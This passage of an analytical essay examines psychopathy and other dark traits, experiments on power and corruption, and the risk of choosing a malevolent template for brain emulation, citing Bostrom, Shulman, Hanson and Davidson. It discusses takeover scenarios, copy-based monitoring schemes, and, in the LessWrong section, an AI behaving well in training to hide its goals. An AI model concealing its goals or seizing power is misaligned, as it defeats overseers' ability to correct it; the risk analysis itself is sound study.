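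The umbrella review was partly an answer to this. Gillespie and colleagues call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders and recommend including it in risk assessments. Their results do show that the scores have some predictive value. But they don't answer the circularity argument, because criminal history alone predicts about as well as the checklist. Researchers would have to show that adding the personality items improves a prediction based on criminal history, and Walters's figures for the interpersonal-affective half of the checklist suggest that any improvement would be small.

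Cause and effect are also unclear. In some studies that followed children over time, callous children went on to do more serious harm than other children who had behaved equally badly at the start. Another study found that changes in antisocial behaviour were more likely to produce psychopathic tendencies than to result from them.

A dispute over the use of PCL-R scores in American death penalty trials shows how much the setting matters. Prosecutors have used the scores to argue that a defendant would be violent even in a high-security prison. In 2020 David DeMatteo and a group of other forensic experts said publicly that the scores could not support such predictions. Mark Olver, Robert Hare and others replied that the checklist predicts violence in institutions about as well as other tools do. Both groups can be right, because the other tools also predict it poorly. One meta-analysis of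 five studies put the correlation between PCL-R scores and violence in institutions at 0.14. Guards, locks and other prisoners constrain behaviour so tightly that differences in character have little effect on it.

The sceptics have a strong case against using the checklist in criminal sentencing, but a weaker one against considering callousness when choosing a leader. Even if psychopathy is not one coherent disorder, some people still mind hurting others much less than most do.

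### Misconduct at work and selfishness in games

Harm done by employees should resemble what a bad leader does more closely than reoffending does. O'Boyle and colleagues' meta-analysis of the dark triad found slightly poorer work among psychopathic and Machiavellian employees. It also looked at misconduct such as theft, sabotage, unexcused absence and bullying.

| Trait | Corrected correlation with job performance | Corrected correlation with misconduct |
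|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Psychopathy, supposedly the most dangerous of the three, was almost unrelated to misconduct, with a correlation of 0.07. This may be partly because most of these studies used an old clinical scale. Employees' scores on it varied less than those of the people used to set its norms, which weakens a correlation, but the usual correction would raise the figure only to about 0.09. The scale itself may be poor, since the newer meta-analysis of 166 samples did find more misconduct among psychopathic employees. The high figure for narcissism is also uncertain, because O'Boyle and colleagues had only nine samples with 2,708 people, according to *Narcissism and Counterproductive Work Behavior (CWB)*, a later meta-analysis meant to update theirs.

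The link between psychopathy and misconduct was even weaker among people in positions of authority, who in this research include police and prison officers as well as managers. One explanation is that psychopathic people who reach such positions are those who can control themselves. O'Boyle and colleagues also suggest that people with authority do harm in ways the questionnaires don't cover. A callous police officer, for example, may never steal from the station but may provoke a suspect to have an excuse to use force. A chief executive or a minister can likewise ruin people without breaking a rule. If this second explanation is right, studies of workplace misconduct are less informative about people with more power.

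Researchers who use games don't have to decide what counts as misconduct. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever is left. When Moshagen and his colleagues introduced the Dark Factor, they used this game among other tests, and people with higher Dark Factor scores gave less away. This is evidence that the questionnaire measures more than a willingness to say unpleasant things about oneself. But an anonymous player who keeps all the money does a stranger little harm, and many people who would do that would never injure anyone.

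### The people nobody catches

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that researchers study the wrong people. They are concerned with dictators who could endanger humanity's long-term future. They think someone who scores high on the interpersonal-affective half of the PCL-R and low on the other half is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. Impulsive people commit crimes, get caught and are diagnosed, whereas callous people with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist and are seldom convicted. The cleverest also know they must hide what they are like, so they behave well in public and give harmless answers on tests.

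The first part of this argument is well supported. Most research on psychopathy uses prisoners and patients, and a personality disorder diagnosis usually requires that the person is in trouble. Selecting people this way can badly distort the findings. Suppose that impulsive and self-controlled people are equally common among the callous, and that courts send 30% of the impulsive ones to prison but only 2% of the others. Then 94% of the callous people in prison will be impulsive, and a researcher working there could easily mistake impulsiveness for part of the condition.

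The claim about faking also has some support, since people with psychopathic traits seem to be better than others at falsifying questionnaires.

Whether many such people exist is much less certain. The two halves of the checklist correlate positively, so callous people are on average more impulsive than others, and callous people with self-control must be rarer than in the example above. In one of the few attempts to find them, Stephanie Mullins-Sweatt and her colleagues (2010) asked psychologists, lawyers and academics to describe someone they knew and considered a successful psychopath. They described people who resembled the textbook psychopath in most ways but were more conscientious. This shows that professionals can think of people who fit the type, but not how common such people are or whether the descriptions were accurate.

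Althaus and Baumann are fairly open that it is conjecture to call callous people with patience and self-control the most dangerous of all. In support, they quote the psychology editor Kaja Perina, who says that researchers are "forced to conjecture about the really successful ones". Patience and self-control would clearly help a callous person gain power and keep it. They might also make that person a less destructive ruler, since someone who thinks ahead has reasons to avoid wars he could lose. If the worst people leave no trace, finding few of them would not be evidence for or against the claim.

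Close colleagues often recognize that a person is callous, but their knowledge may not reach those who make the appointment, or may come too late to matter. Althaus and Baumann point out that Churchill and Truman both thought for a time that they could rely on Stalin, and that Chamberlain trusted Hitler. These men had met the dictators only a few times. People who worked with the dictators daily sometimes judged them better, and Lenin recommended in 1923 that the party remove Stalin as its general secretary. In ordinary workplaces, Babiak's high scorers impressed colleagues as communicators, but the same colleagues rated them much lower as team players.

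Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that nobody can fake, perhaps based on how the brain responds to another person's pain. The main obstacle they identify is that researchers would need brain scans of people known to be malevolent, and the only people known with certainty to be malevolent are those who have been caught. If those are mostly impulsive offenders, the test might miss malevolent people with more self-control, whom it was meant to find.

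### Why a low score is weak reassurance

Even if someone answers honestly, a low score is weaker evidence than it seems. Dark traits are continuous, so a score just below a cut-off means little. A score near the bottom of the scale is better evidence, but psychopathy correlates too weakly with dangerousness for such a score to rule out much.

People can do great harm for reasons these traits don't cover. Psychopathy and narcissism scales measure whether people put themselves first, but someone who sincerely wants nothing for himself can still kill for a cause. Maximilien Robespierre, nicknamed "the Incorruptible", was famous for his modest life, and his supporters admired his honesty, but he helped to lead the Terror of 1793 and 1794. Nobody can say how he would have scored on a modern questionnaire.

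Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that fanatical ideologies have shaped history far more than individual personalities have. They focus on personality partly because many people already work against extremism. They also argue that ideology and personality are hard to separate. In several studies, people with darker traits were more drawn to political violence and to ideologies that favour one group dominating another. People high in the Dark Factor can sincerely believe that their victims deserve to be harmed, so a leader may have both sincere convictions and dark traits.

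Althaus and Baumann argue that character matters even when the ideology is the same by comparing Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who were also Marxist-Leninists but did far less harm. The comparison is partly convincing, but Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, sending people to their deaths. He released prisoners once he held power himself, so his personality alone can't explain either action.

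They also list rulers who governed fairly well with few checks on their power, among them Marcus Aurelius. By every account he was conscientious and self-critical, yet he spent much of his reign at war and ruled an empire that practiced slavery. Even a person with excellent trait scores will usually share the moral blind spots of their time, and with enough power can impose them on everyone else.

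### Experiments that hand out power

To find out whether power itself corrupts people, experimenters assign it at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015) did this with business students in Switzerland and paid them real money.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers made 162 of 478 students leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could accept a default division of the money, make it more equal, or take extra at the followers' expense. Taking extra always cost the followers 1.2 times what the leader gained. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which let them take three times as much. Of the leaders with one follower and three options, 39% took extra. The share was about 60% among leaders with either three followers or the fourth option, and 78% among those with both.

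The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% said a leader should take extra. The researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower. A randomly chosen 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the additional option in the third. A hundred points were worth $2, and the leaders earned $59 on average.

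| Situation | Leader's choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One follower | Default | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| One follower | Take extra | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Three followers | Default | 100 | 70 | 310 |
| Three followers | Take extra | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Three followers, third stage | Take much more | 250 | 10 | 280 |

Almost none of the leaders had said beforehand that taking extra was responsible. Among the leaders who hadn't said this, 81% of those given more power took extra at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. The estimated chance that a leader would take extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39% for those who gained power, and stayed at 13% to 15% for the rest.

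This is good evidence that the situation changed how people behaved, but weaker evidence that power was the cause. With three followers, each follower loses 20 points instead of 60 when the leader takes extra, so the leader does less harm to any one person. The rise in the second stage, when leaders gained followers, was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when the possible gain from a single decision tripled from $1 to $3. Someone who resists $1 but gives in to $3 may only be responding to a larger temptation. Power in real life also brings larger temptations, so the result is still relevant, but it can't separate the effect of power from the effect of temptation.

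The students had taken a test of honesty-humility weeks earlier. Those with higher scores took less at the start (a standardised coefficient of −0.33). But honesty did not reduce the effect of added power, and leaders with high scores got worse about as fast as the others.

Leaders with high testosterone got worse faster than those with low levels, though both groups got worse. Mead and colleagues (2018) later reported that power raised the entitled and exploitative part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. Both findings need repeating in larger samples. If the second is right, power can change the trait a test is supposed to measure, so a score from before an appointment could be out of date soon after it.

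Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how central being caring, fair and honest is to a person's view of themselves. In an experiment with about 100 students, some wrote about a time when they had power over someone and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points improved their chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the lottery would be cancelled if the group took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. This suggests that power strengthens the moral tendencies people already have, and can make those with a strong moral identity less selfish.

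The two studies reach different conclusions about whether good character protects people from the effects of power. Bendahan and colleagues have the stronger design, since their leaders actually controlled other people's money, while the students in the other experiment only recalled having power and may have guessed what the researchers expected. But 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting whether one trait changes the effect of another, so the study could have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty. The studies also measured different traits, honesty-humility and moral identity. Someone who rarely cheats may not think of himself as a moral person, while being moral may be central to how a fanatic sees himself.

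### From a few dollars to unchecked power

None of the leaders in these experiments could hurt anyone seriously, and their power ended within hours, so the percentages can't be applied to people with unchecked power. A student who takes three dollars from strangers might be horrified at the idea of imprisoning them, and most people probably have limits that the games don't test. The games also rely on players wanting money. A ruler who already owns everything doesn't need his subjects' money, and what he does may depend more on whom he resents, what he believes and whether he feels safe.

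Other differences between the experiments and unchecked power make the results look too reassuring. The experiments leave out flattery, rivals who want the leader dead, and years in which each small abuse makes the next one easier. The students also knew that researchers would see their choices, though nobody could link the choices to their names.

It is plausible that personality matters more when nothing restrains it, but the experiment that tested this most directly found that honesty did not matter more when leaders gained power. Psychologists call a setting with few rules and consequences a weak situation, and they expect people's behavior to differ more there than in a prison or an office. If they are right, a correlation of 0.28 understates how well the traits would predict a dictator's conduct.

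The only cases of nearly unchecked power come from history. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of each change in leadership was close to random. Economic growth shifted after these deaths, mainly in autocracies, so it matters who rules when few institutions constrain the ruler. But the study doesn't show which traits made the difference. To find that out, researchers have to rely on descriptions of dead rulers, which hindsight can distort, as Althaus and Baumann concede.

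## How likely is it that a person chosen for brain emulation would have these traits?

If an emulation project picked someone at random from the general population, the chance of picking a psychopath would equal the prevalence, about 0.5% to 2%. Nobody seriously proposes choosing at random, and other methods could raise or lower the chance, but there are no data for most of them. The choice matters because every copy starts with the character of the person whose brain the project scans.

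### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger in *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways for humanity to die out or lose most of its potential. He imagines that scientists upload a person before anyone builds human-level AI. The upload keeps the person's memories, skills and values but is much easier to improve than a brain, because engineers can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. It might eventually learn to improve itself, with each version better at making the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become far more intelligent than everyone else and stop other people from uploading. The future would then reflect one egoistical person's preferences, which in the worst case, Bostrom writes, would be "worse than worthless".

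Copying offers another route to power. In Bostrom's later essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how a government could save one emulation at a moment when its loyalties are known, then run billions of copies as soldiers, officials and police. The government would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, so their views would never drift. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that this system could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent, and he recommends selecting and testing early emulations carefully.

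The economist Robin Hanson expects the labour market to produce a similar concentration. He argued in 1994 that employers would keep copying skilled emulations until wages fell to the cost of running the hardware. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies of fewer than about a thousand people, because employers prefer the most productive ones.

Drawing on Bostrom and Hanson, Althaus and Baumann say it is crucial that the first people to be emulated are screened for malevolence, their word for strongly elevated dark traits. They also see an opportunity, since a reliable test at this stage could make a whole population of emulations less malevolent than humanity is. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, instead treats emulation as an unstable stage that might help researchers build safe AI. *Risks from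 malevolent actors*, a short profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the size of the problem unclear and mentions very little work on it.

### The steps of the argument

The worry depends on several assumptions all holding, and the one about timing is probably the weakest. Emulation has to arrive before AI systems that could do the same things, or at least early enough to compete with them. When Shulman wrote, a technical roadmap suggested that human emulation might be feasible by mid-century, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. Even if emulation comes too late, somebody still has to decide what powerful AI systems should aim for. Some plans for making AI safe rely on feedback from one person or a small panel, and Althaus and Baumann would screen those people too. Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals.

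The copy also has to keep the template's character, or screening the template will achieve little. Bostrom assumes the copy will keep it, because he counts an upload as successful only if it preserves the original's values. A real scan might be less faithful, and engineers would be tempted to alter the emulation. Shulman expects that most experimental changes, such as simulated drugs or surgery, would leave it impaired or mentally ill. Changes that raised its intelligence might also shift its values without anyone noticing.

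Early emulations would then have to gain great power, and Hanson and Bostrom picture very different worlds in which this might happen. In Hanson's economy, many families of copies compete for work, so a callous family faces rivals, customers and laws. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson mentions having debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected a single powerful mind to rule the world soon. Whoever owns the computers can also switch an emulation off, at least until it has copies elsewhere. Shulman doubts that competition would keep power dispersed. An emulation economy might double within weeks, and the country that grew fastest could soon disarm the others.

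Power on this scale requires copies that cooperate, and copies of a callous person might not. In Shulman's account, the great advantage goes to groups whose members will accept deletion for a shared goal. A narcissist may like the idea of a million copies of himself, but each copy may refuse to be deleted for the sake of the others. Copies of a treacherous person would also know that they couldn't fully trust one another. Shulman's partial answer is that even someone who cares only about his own future selves would want those selves to care about each other, and could train them to. Still, copies of a generous person would probably be more united than copies of a selfish one, which weakens the case for thinking that a psychopath's copies would be especially powerful.

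The argument also assumes that a project could misjudge its template. The best reply, in Shulman's paper, is that developers could put a copy through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing its software, then return to the saved state and try something else. The next copy would remember nothing of the earlier trials. They could even convince a copy that it ruled the world and watch what it did, an experiment that psychologists can't run on people.

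Developers would learn far more from such tests than from a questionnaire, but a clever template would know about the tests before the scan and could resolve to behave well until certain that a situation was real. Nobody yet knows how to read a person's motives from brain activity, simulated or not. If emulations are conscious, testing them would also mean creating and deleting many people, some of them in distress. The tests would protect no one if the template ran the project and decided which results counted.

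### Ways of choosing a template

Althaus and Baumann point out that rulers chosen by lottery or heredity are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Fierce competition may make malevolent rulers more common, while good selection may make them rarer. The same reasoning applies to the people chosen as templates for brain emulation.

Even if people were chosen by lottery, the rate of psychopathy among those scanned would match the population rate only if nobody could refuse. Suppose that 10% of ordinary people would agree to a scan, compared with 20% of psychopathic people. If 1.2% of the population were psychopathic, 2.4% of those who agreed would be.

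The likelihood that a volunteer would have these traits depends on who comes forward. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so volunteers might be dying patients, enthusiasts for the technology, or people who want to live for ever. They would also need to believe that a person can survive the destruction of their body. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Bold people might fear the procedure less, and vain people might like the result more, but no study has measured the personalities of would-be uploaders.

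Shulman expects the best candidates for emulation to combine high productivity with suitable values and a willingness to let copies of themselves be deleted. If the selection process resembled ordinary promotion, psychopathy would be slightly more common among those chosen than in the general population, because it is weakly linked with becoming a leader. But an institution could screen candidates much more carefully. Before granting a top-secret clearance, governments may interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours and review psychiatric records. Althaus and Baumann cite this as evidence that people accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high.

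Whoever controls the project could ignore these procedures and scan himself or a friend deeply indebted to him. The relevant rate would then be the one among people who end up controlling such projects, which no one has measured.

| Way of choosing | Rate of psychopathy | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery without refusals | 1.2% | Measured, though in few and mixed samples |
| Lottery with refusals | 2.4% | Assumes that psychopathic people accept twice as often |
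| Selection similar to promotion | 1.9% | Calculated from a correlation measured mostly in students and employees |
| Volunteers | Unknown | No data |
| Choice by the project's controller | 11% | Assumes that psychopathic people are ten times as likely to gain control |

Only the first row is a measured prevalence, and it would be 0.27% or 4.5% with other cut-offs or instruments. Rates of narcissistic personality disorder also depend on the definition. Narcissism is much more closely linked than psychopathy to wanting to lead, so a project that relies on volunteers is likely to attract more narcissists than psychopaths.

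### One mind in many copies

A rate of 1.2% means something different when the people are copies. In a country with a million officials, each as likely to be a psychopath as anyone in the population, about 12,000 would be psychopaths, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 300. They could do a lot of damage, but the other 988,000 could outvote, investigate and arrest them.

Now imagine that all million officials are copies of one person from the same population. Across many such countries, the average number of psychopaths is still 12,000, but 98.8% of the countries have none, and in the other 1.2% every official is a psychopath. In those countries, there is no honest colleague to refuse an order or call the police. If the copies can get along, a dictator who is one of them would also have less to worry about from his generals than an ordinary dictator does, because they would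 share his motives.

A project could spread the risk by choosing several templates. If each has a chance p of being a psychopath, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n templates is a psychopath is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate in the pool | 1 template | 10 templates | 100 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 0.27% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |

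Using more templates makes it more likely that the group includes a psychopath but far less likely that psychopaths make up most of it. Even at a rate of 4.5%, the chance that six or more of ten templates are psychopaths is about 1.5 in a million. Ten templates are therefore much safer than one if the families of copies share power and can overrule one another. But if any family could release a weapon or seize the computers unaided, a single psychopath would be dangerous, and at a rate of 1.2%, using ten templates raises the chance of including at least one to 11%.

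Shulman describes a way for families of copies to monitor each other. Joint inspection teams would contain a copy from every family and run inside a program whose code anyone could check. All members would see the same sensory feeds, and each could raise the alarm separately. Their other messages would have to be short and public, to prevent secret codes. He designed this for enforcing treaties between states that distrust each other, but it would suit a council of templates equally well.

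The calculation for ten templates fails if the same flaw affects every choice, and having ten then offers much less protection. Suppose that in one project out of ten a callous insider controls the list, and each person he picks has an even chance of being a psychopath. In such a project, psychopaths hold at least six of the ten places 38% of the time. Averaged over all projects, the chance of a psychopathic majority is then nearly 4%, instead of 1.5 in a million.

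### What a test would achieve

The value of a screening test depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of psychopaths it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of other people it correctly clears. Suppose that 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 1.2% of them are psychopaths. The 90% figures are illustrative, and no existing test is known to reach both for ambitious candidates with clean records.

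| | Psychopaths | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 108 | 988 |
| Pass the test | 12 | 8,892 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 |

Among the 8,904 people who pass, 12 are psychopaths, or 0.13%. The test cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it was. But 988 of the 1,096 people who fail, about 90%, are not psychopaths.

False alarms are tolerable when a job has a handful of places, because nearly 9,000 candidates remain. They do more harm to the people wrongly flagged if the results become public. Althaus and Baumann also worry that governments might use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that people would consider it unfair to judge someone by a trait instead of their conduct.

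The example assumes that psychopaths who want the post are as easy to detect as any others. If skilled faking cuts the test's sensitivity to 30%, it catches only 36 of the 120, and 84 pass. The rate among those who pass is then 0.9%, compared with a starting rate of 1.2%. The project would have rejected a tenth of its candidates for very little extra safety, and the people running it might think it much safer than it was.

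Repeating the test won't necessarily help, because someone who can fool one interviewer can probably fool the next. If errors were independent, two rounds at 90% sensitivity would reduce the rate of psychopathy to about 0.015%. But if the sensitivity is 30% because 80 of the 120 psychopaths always pass and the test catches 90% of the other 40, a second round removes only three or four more psychopaths, along with another 889 non-psychopaths. The rate then rises from 0.94% to 0.99%, as it does whenever a test removes a smaller share of the psychopaths than of the non-psychopaths.

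Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising than repeating the same test. A candidate who prepares harmless answers may not have influenced what his former employees will say. Althaus and Baumann suggest interviewing past associates and hiring investigators, though they warn that a malevolent person may have charmed, bribed or misled some of the witnesses. Tests on the emulation itself would add another kind of evidence. Nobody knows how far any combination could cut the rate, because none has been tried on people with so much to gain from passing.

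### People who seize power

Screening requires someone other than the candidate to decide who is emulated. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person using AI to seize control of the world with an AI seizing control for itself. He presents the argument as a rough research note and has limited confidence in it. He thinks people who are willing to take over are more likely than others to have dark-triad traits. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely for an AI.

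Evolution and daily life often favor selfishness when people can get away with it, but developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest, and can monitor them closely. Davidson judged the AI systems of early 2025 to be nicer and more selfless than people, and expects future systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would.

But a person or AI that took over the world would not be average. Such an AI would lack some of the goals or limits its developers intended, so its values would probably be worse than average too. Davidson thinks they may be only moderately worse, because training could give an AI decent values but fail to stop it from pursuing them by force. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

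He also gives reasons for doubt. Some people behave badly mainly to get ahead, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Future AI systems may train largely on automatically scored tasks, which reward productivity rather than kindness. Such systems might use the future for something people would find almost worthless.

Davidson doesn't estimate how strongly a takeover would select for dark traits, but the required strength is easy to calculate. If psychopathic people are k times as likely as others to seize power, and make up a share p of the population, their share of those who seize it is

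kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| How many times likelier (k) | Starting from 1.2% | Starting from 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% |
| 50 | 38% | 70% |

For psychopaths to make up half of those who seize power, k would have to be about 82 with the lower starting rate and 21 with the higher one. Research on ordinary promotion suggests values nearer to 2. The value for coups could be higher, because organising one requires a willingness to harm people that winning a promotion does not, though coups also attract fanatics who want nothing for themselves. Davidson's claim that dark traits would be more common than usual among successful usurpers is quite plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that most usurpers would have them.

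Readers commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong disputed its comparison of humans with AI. Several thought Davidson could be right only if alignment is easy. If it is hard, they argued, a capable AI will behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour is rewarded, so its conduct before a takeover will reveal little about its conduct afterwards.

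Readers also disagreed about extinction. One argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with strange goals might cause extinction as a side effect. He added that people under a tyrant still have a chance of something better. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to show what he would do with it, and that a dictator who could replace his subjects with more agreeable machines might well do so. The first reader thought this unlikely because most human desires, even the desire to be feared by everyone, require other people. Some readers agreed with Davidson, or thought the two kinds of takeover were about equally bad.

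An emulated tyrant wouldn't need sleep or grow old, and could keep copies of himself in many places. He would therefore lack most of the weaknesses that led one reader in that discussion to prefer a human tyrant to an AI, which were that people have to sleep, need affection, die eventually, and have only one body, which others can attack. He would combine a human character with several of the advantages that make people afraid of AI. If Davidson is right about usurpers, using an emulated person as a safer alternative to AI makes sense only when somebody trustworthy controls who is emulated.

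### When the harm is permanent

Even a small chance of emulating someone with these traits can matter more than likelier risks, because the harm might never end. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then reversed some of their policies. Althaus and Baumann imagine a dictator of this kind with an obedient superhuman AI and an uploaded mind that doesn't age. In their scenario, nobody would be left to restrain him, and the world would have lost its chance of a better future.

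Even a good screening test leaves far too much risk by the usual method of comparison, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is. A 50% chance of a cruel government that lasts 20 years amounts to 10 expected years of cruelty. The 0.13% chance that remains after the successful screening test amounts to 1,300 expected years if the government lasts a million years.

This calculation proves less than it seems to. The figure of a million years is invented, and a large enough number would make any probability look intolerable, however small. A regime of copies might also collapse through war, error or quarrels among the copies, so the calculation has to include the chance that it lasts. Refusing to emulate anyone could also do permanent harm if it means a less careful group does it first.

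Permanence also makes ordinary people more dangerous. Suppose a psychopathic template would lead to permanent disaster half the time, and any other template 5% of the time, through bad judgement, ideology or the effects of power. Both figures are guesses. If the template were chosen at random, psychopaths would contribute 0.6 percentage points of risk (1.2% × 50%) and everyone else 4.9 (98.8% × 5%). Screening out every psychopath would reduce the total risk only from 5.5% to 5%. Psychopaths would account for most of the risk only if an ordinary template's chance of causing disaster were below about 0.6%.

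Psychopaths account for more of the danger when someone seizes the project and copies himself. If 38% of such people are psychopaths, as when k is 50, the psychopaths account for 86% of the danger on the same assumptions. Screening for psychopathy would then be very useful, but someone who has already seized the project can refuse the test.
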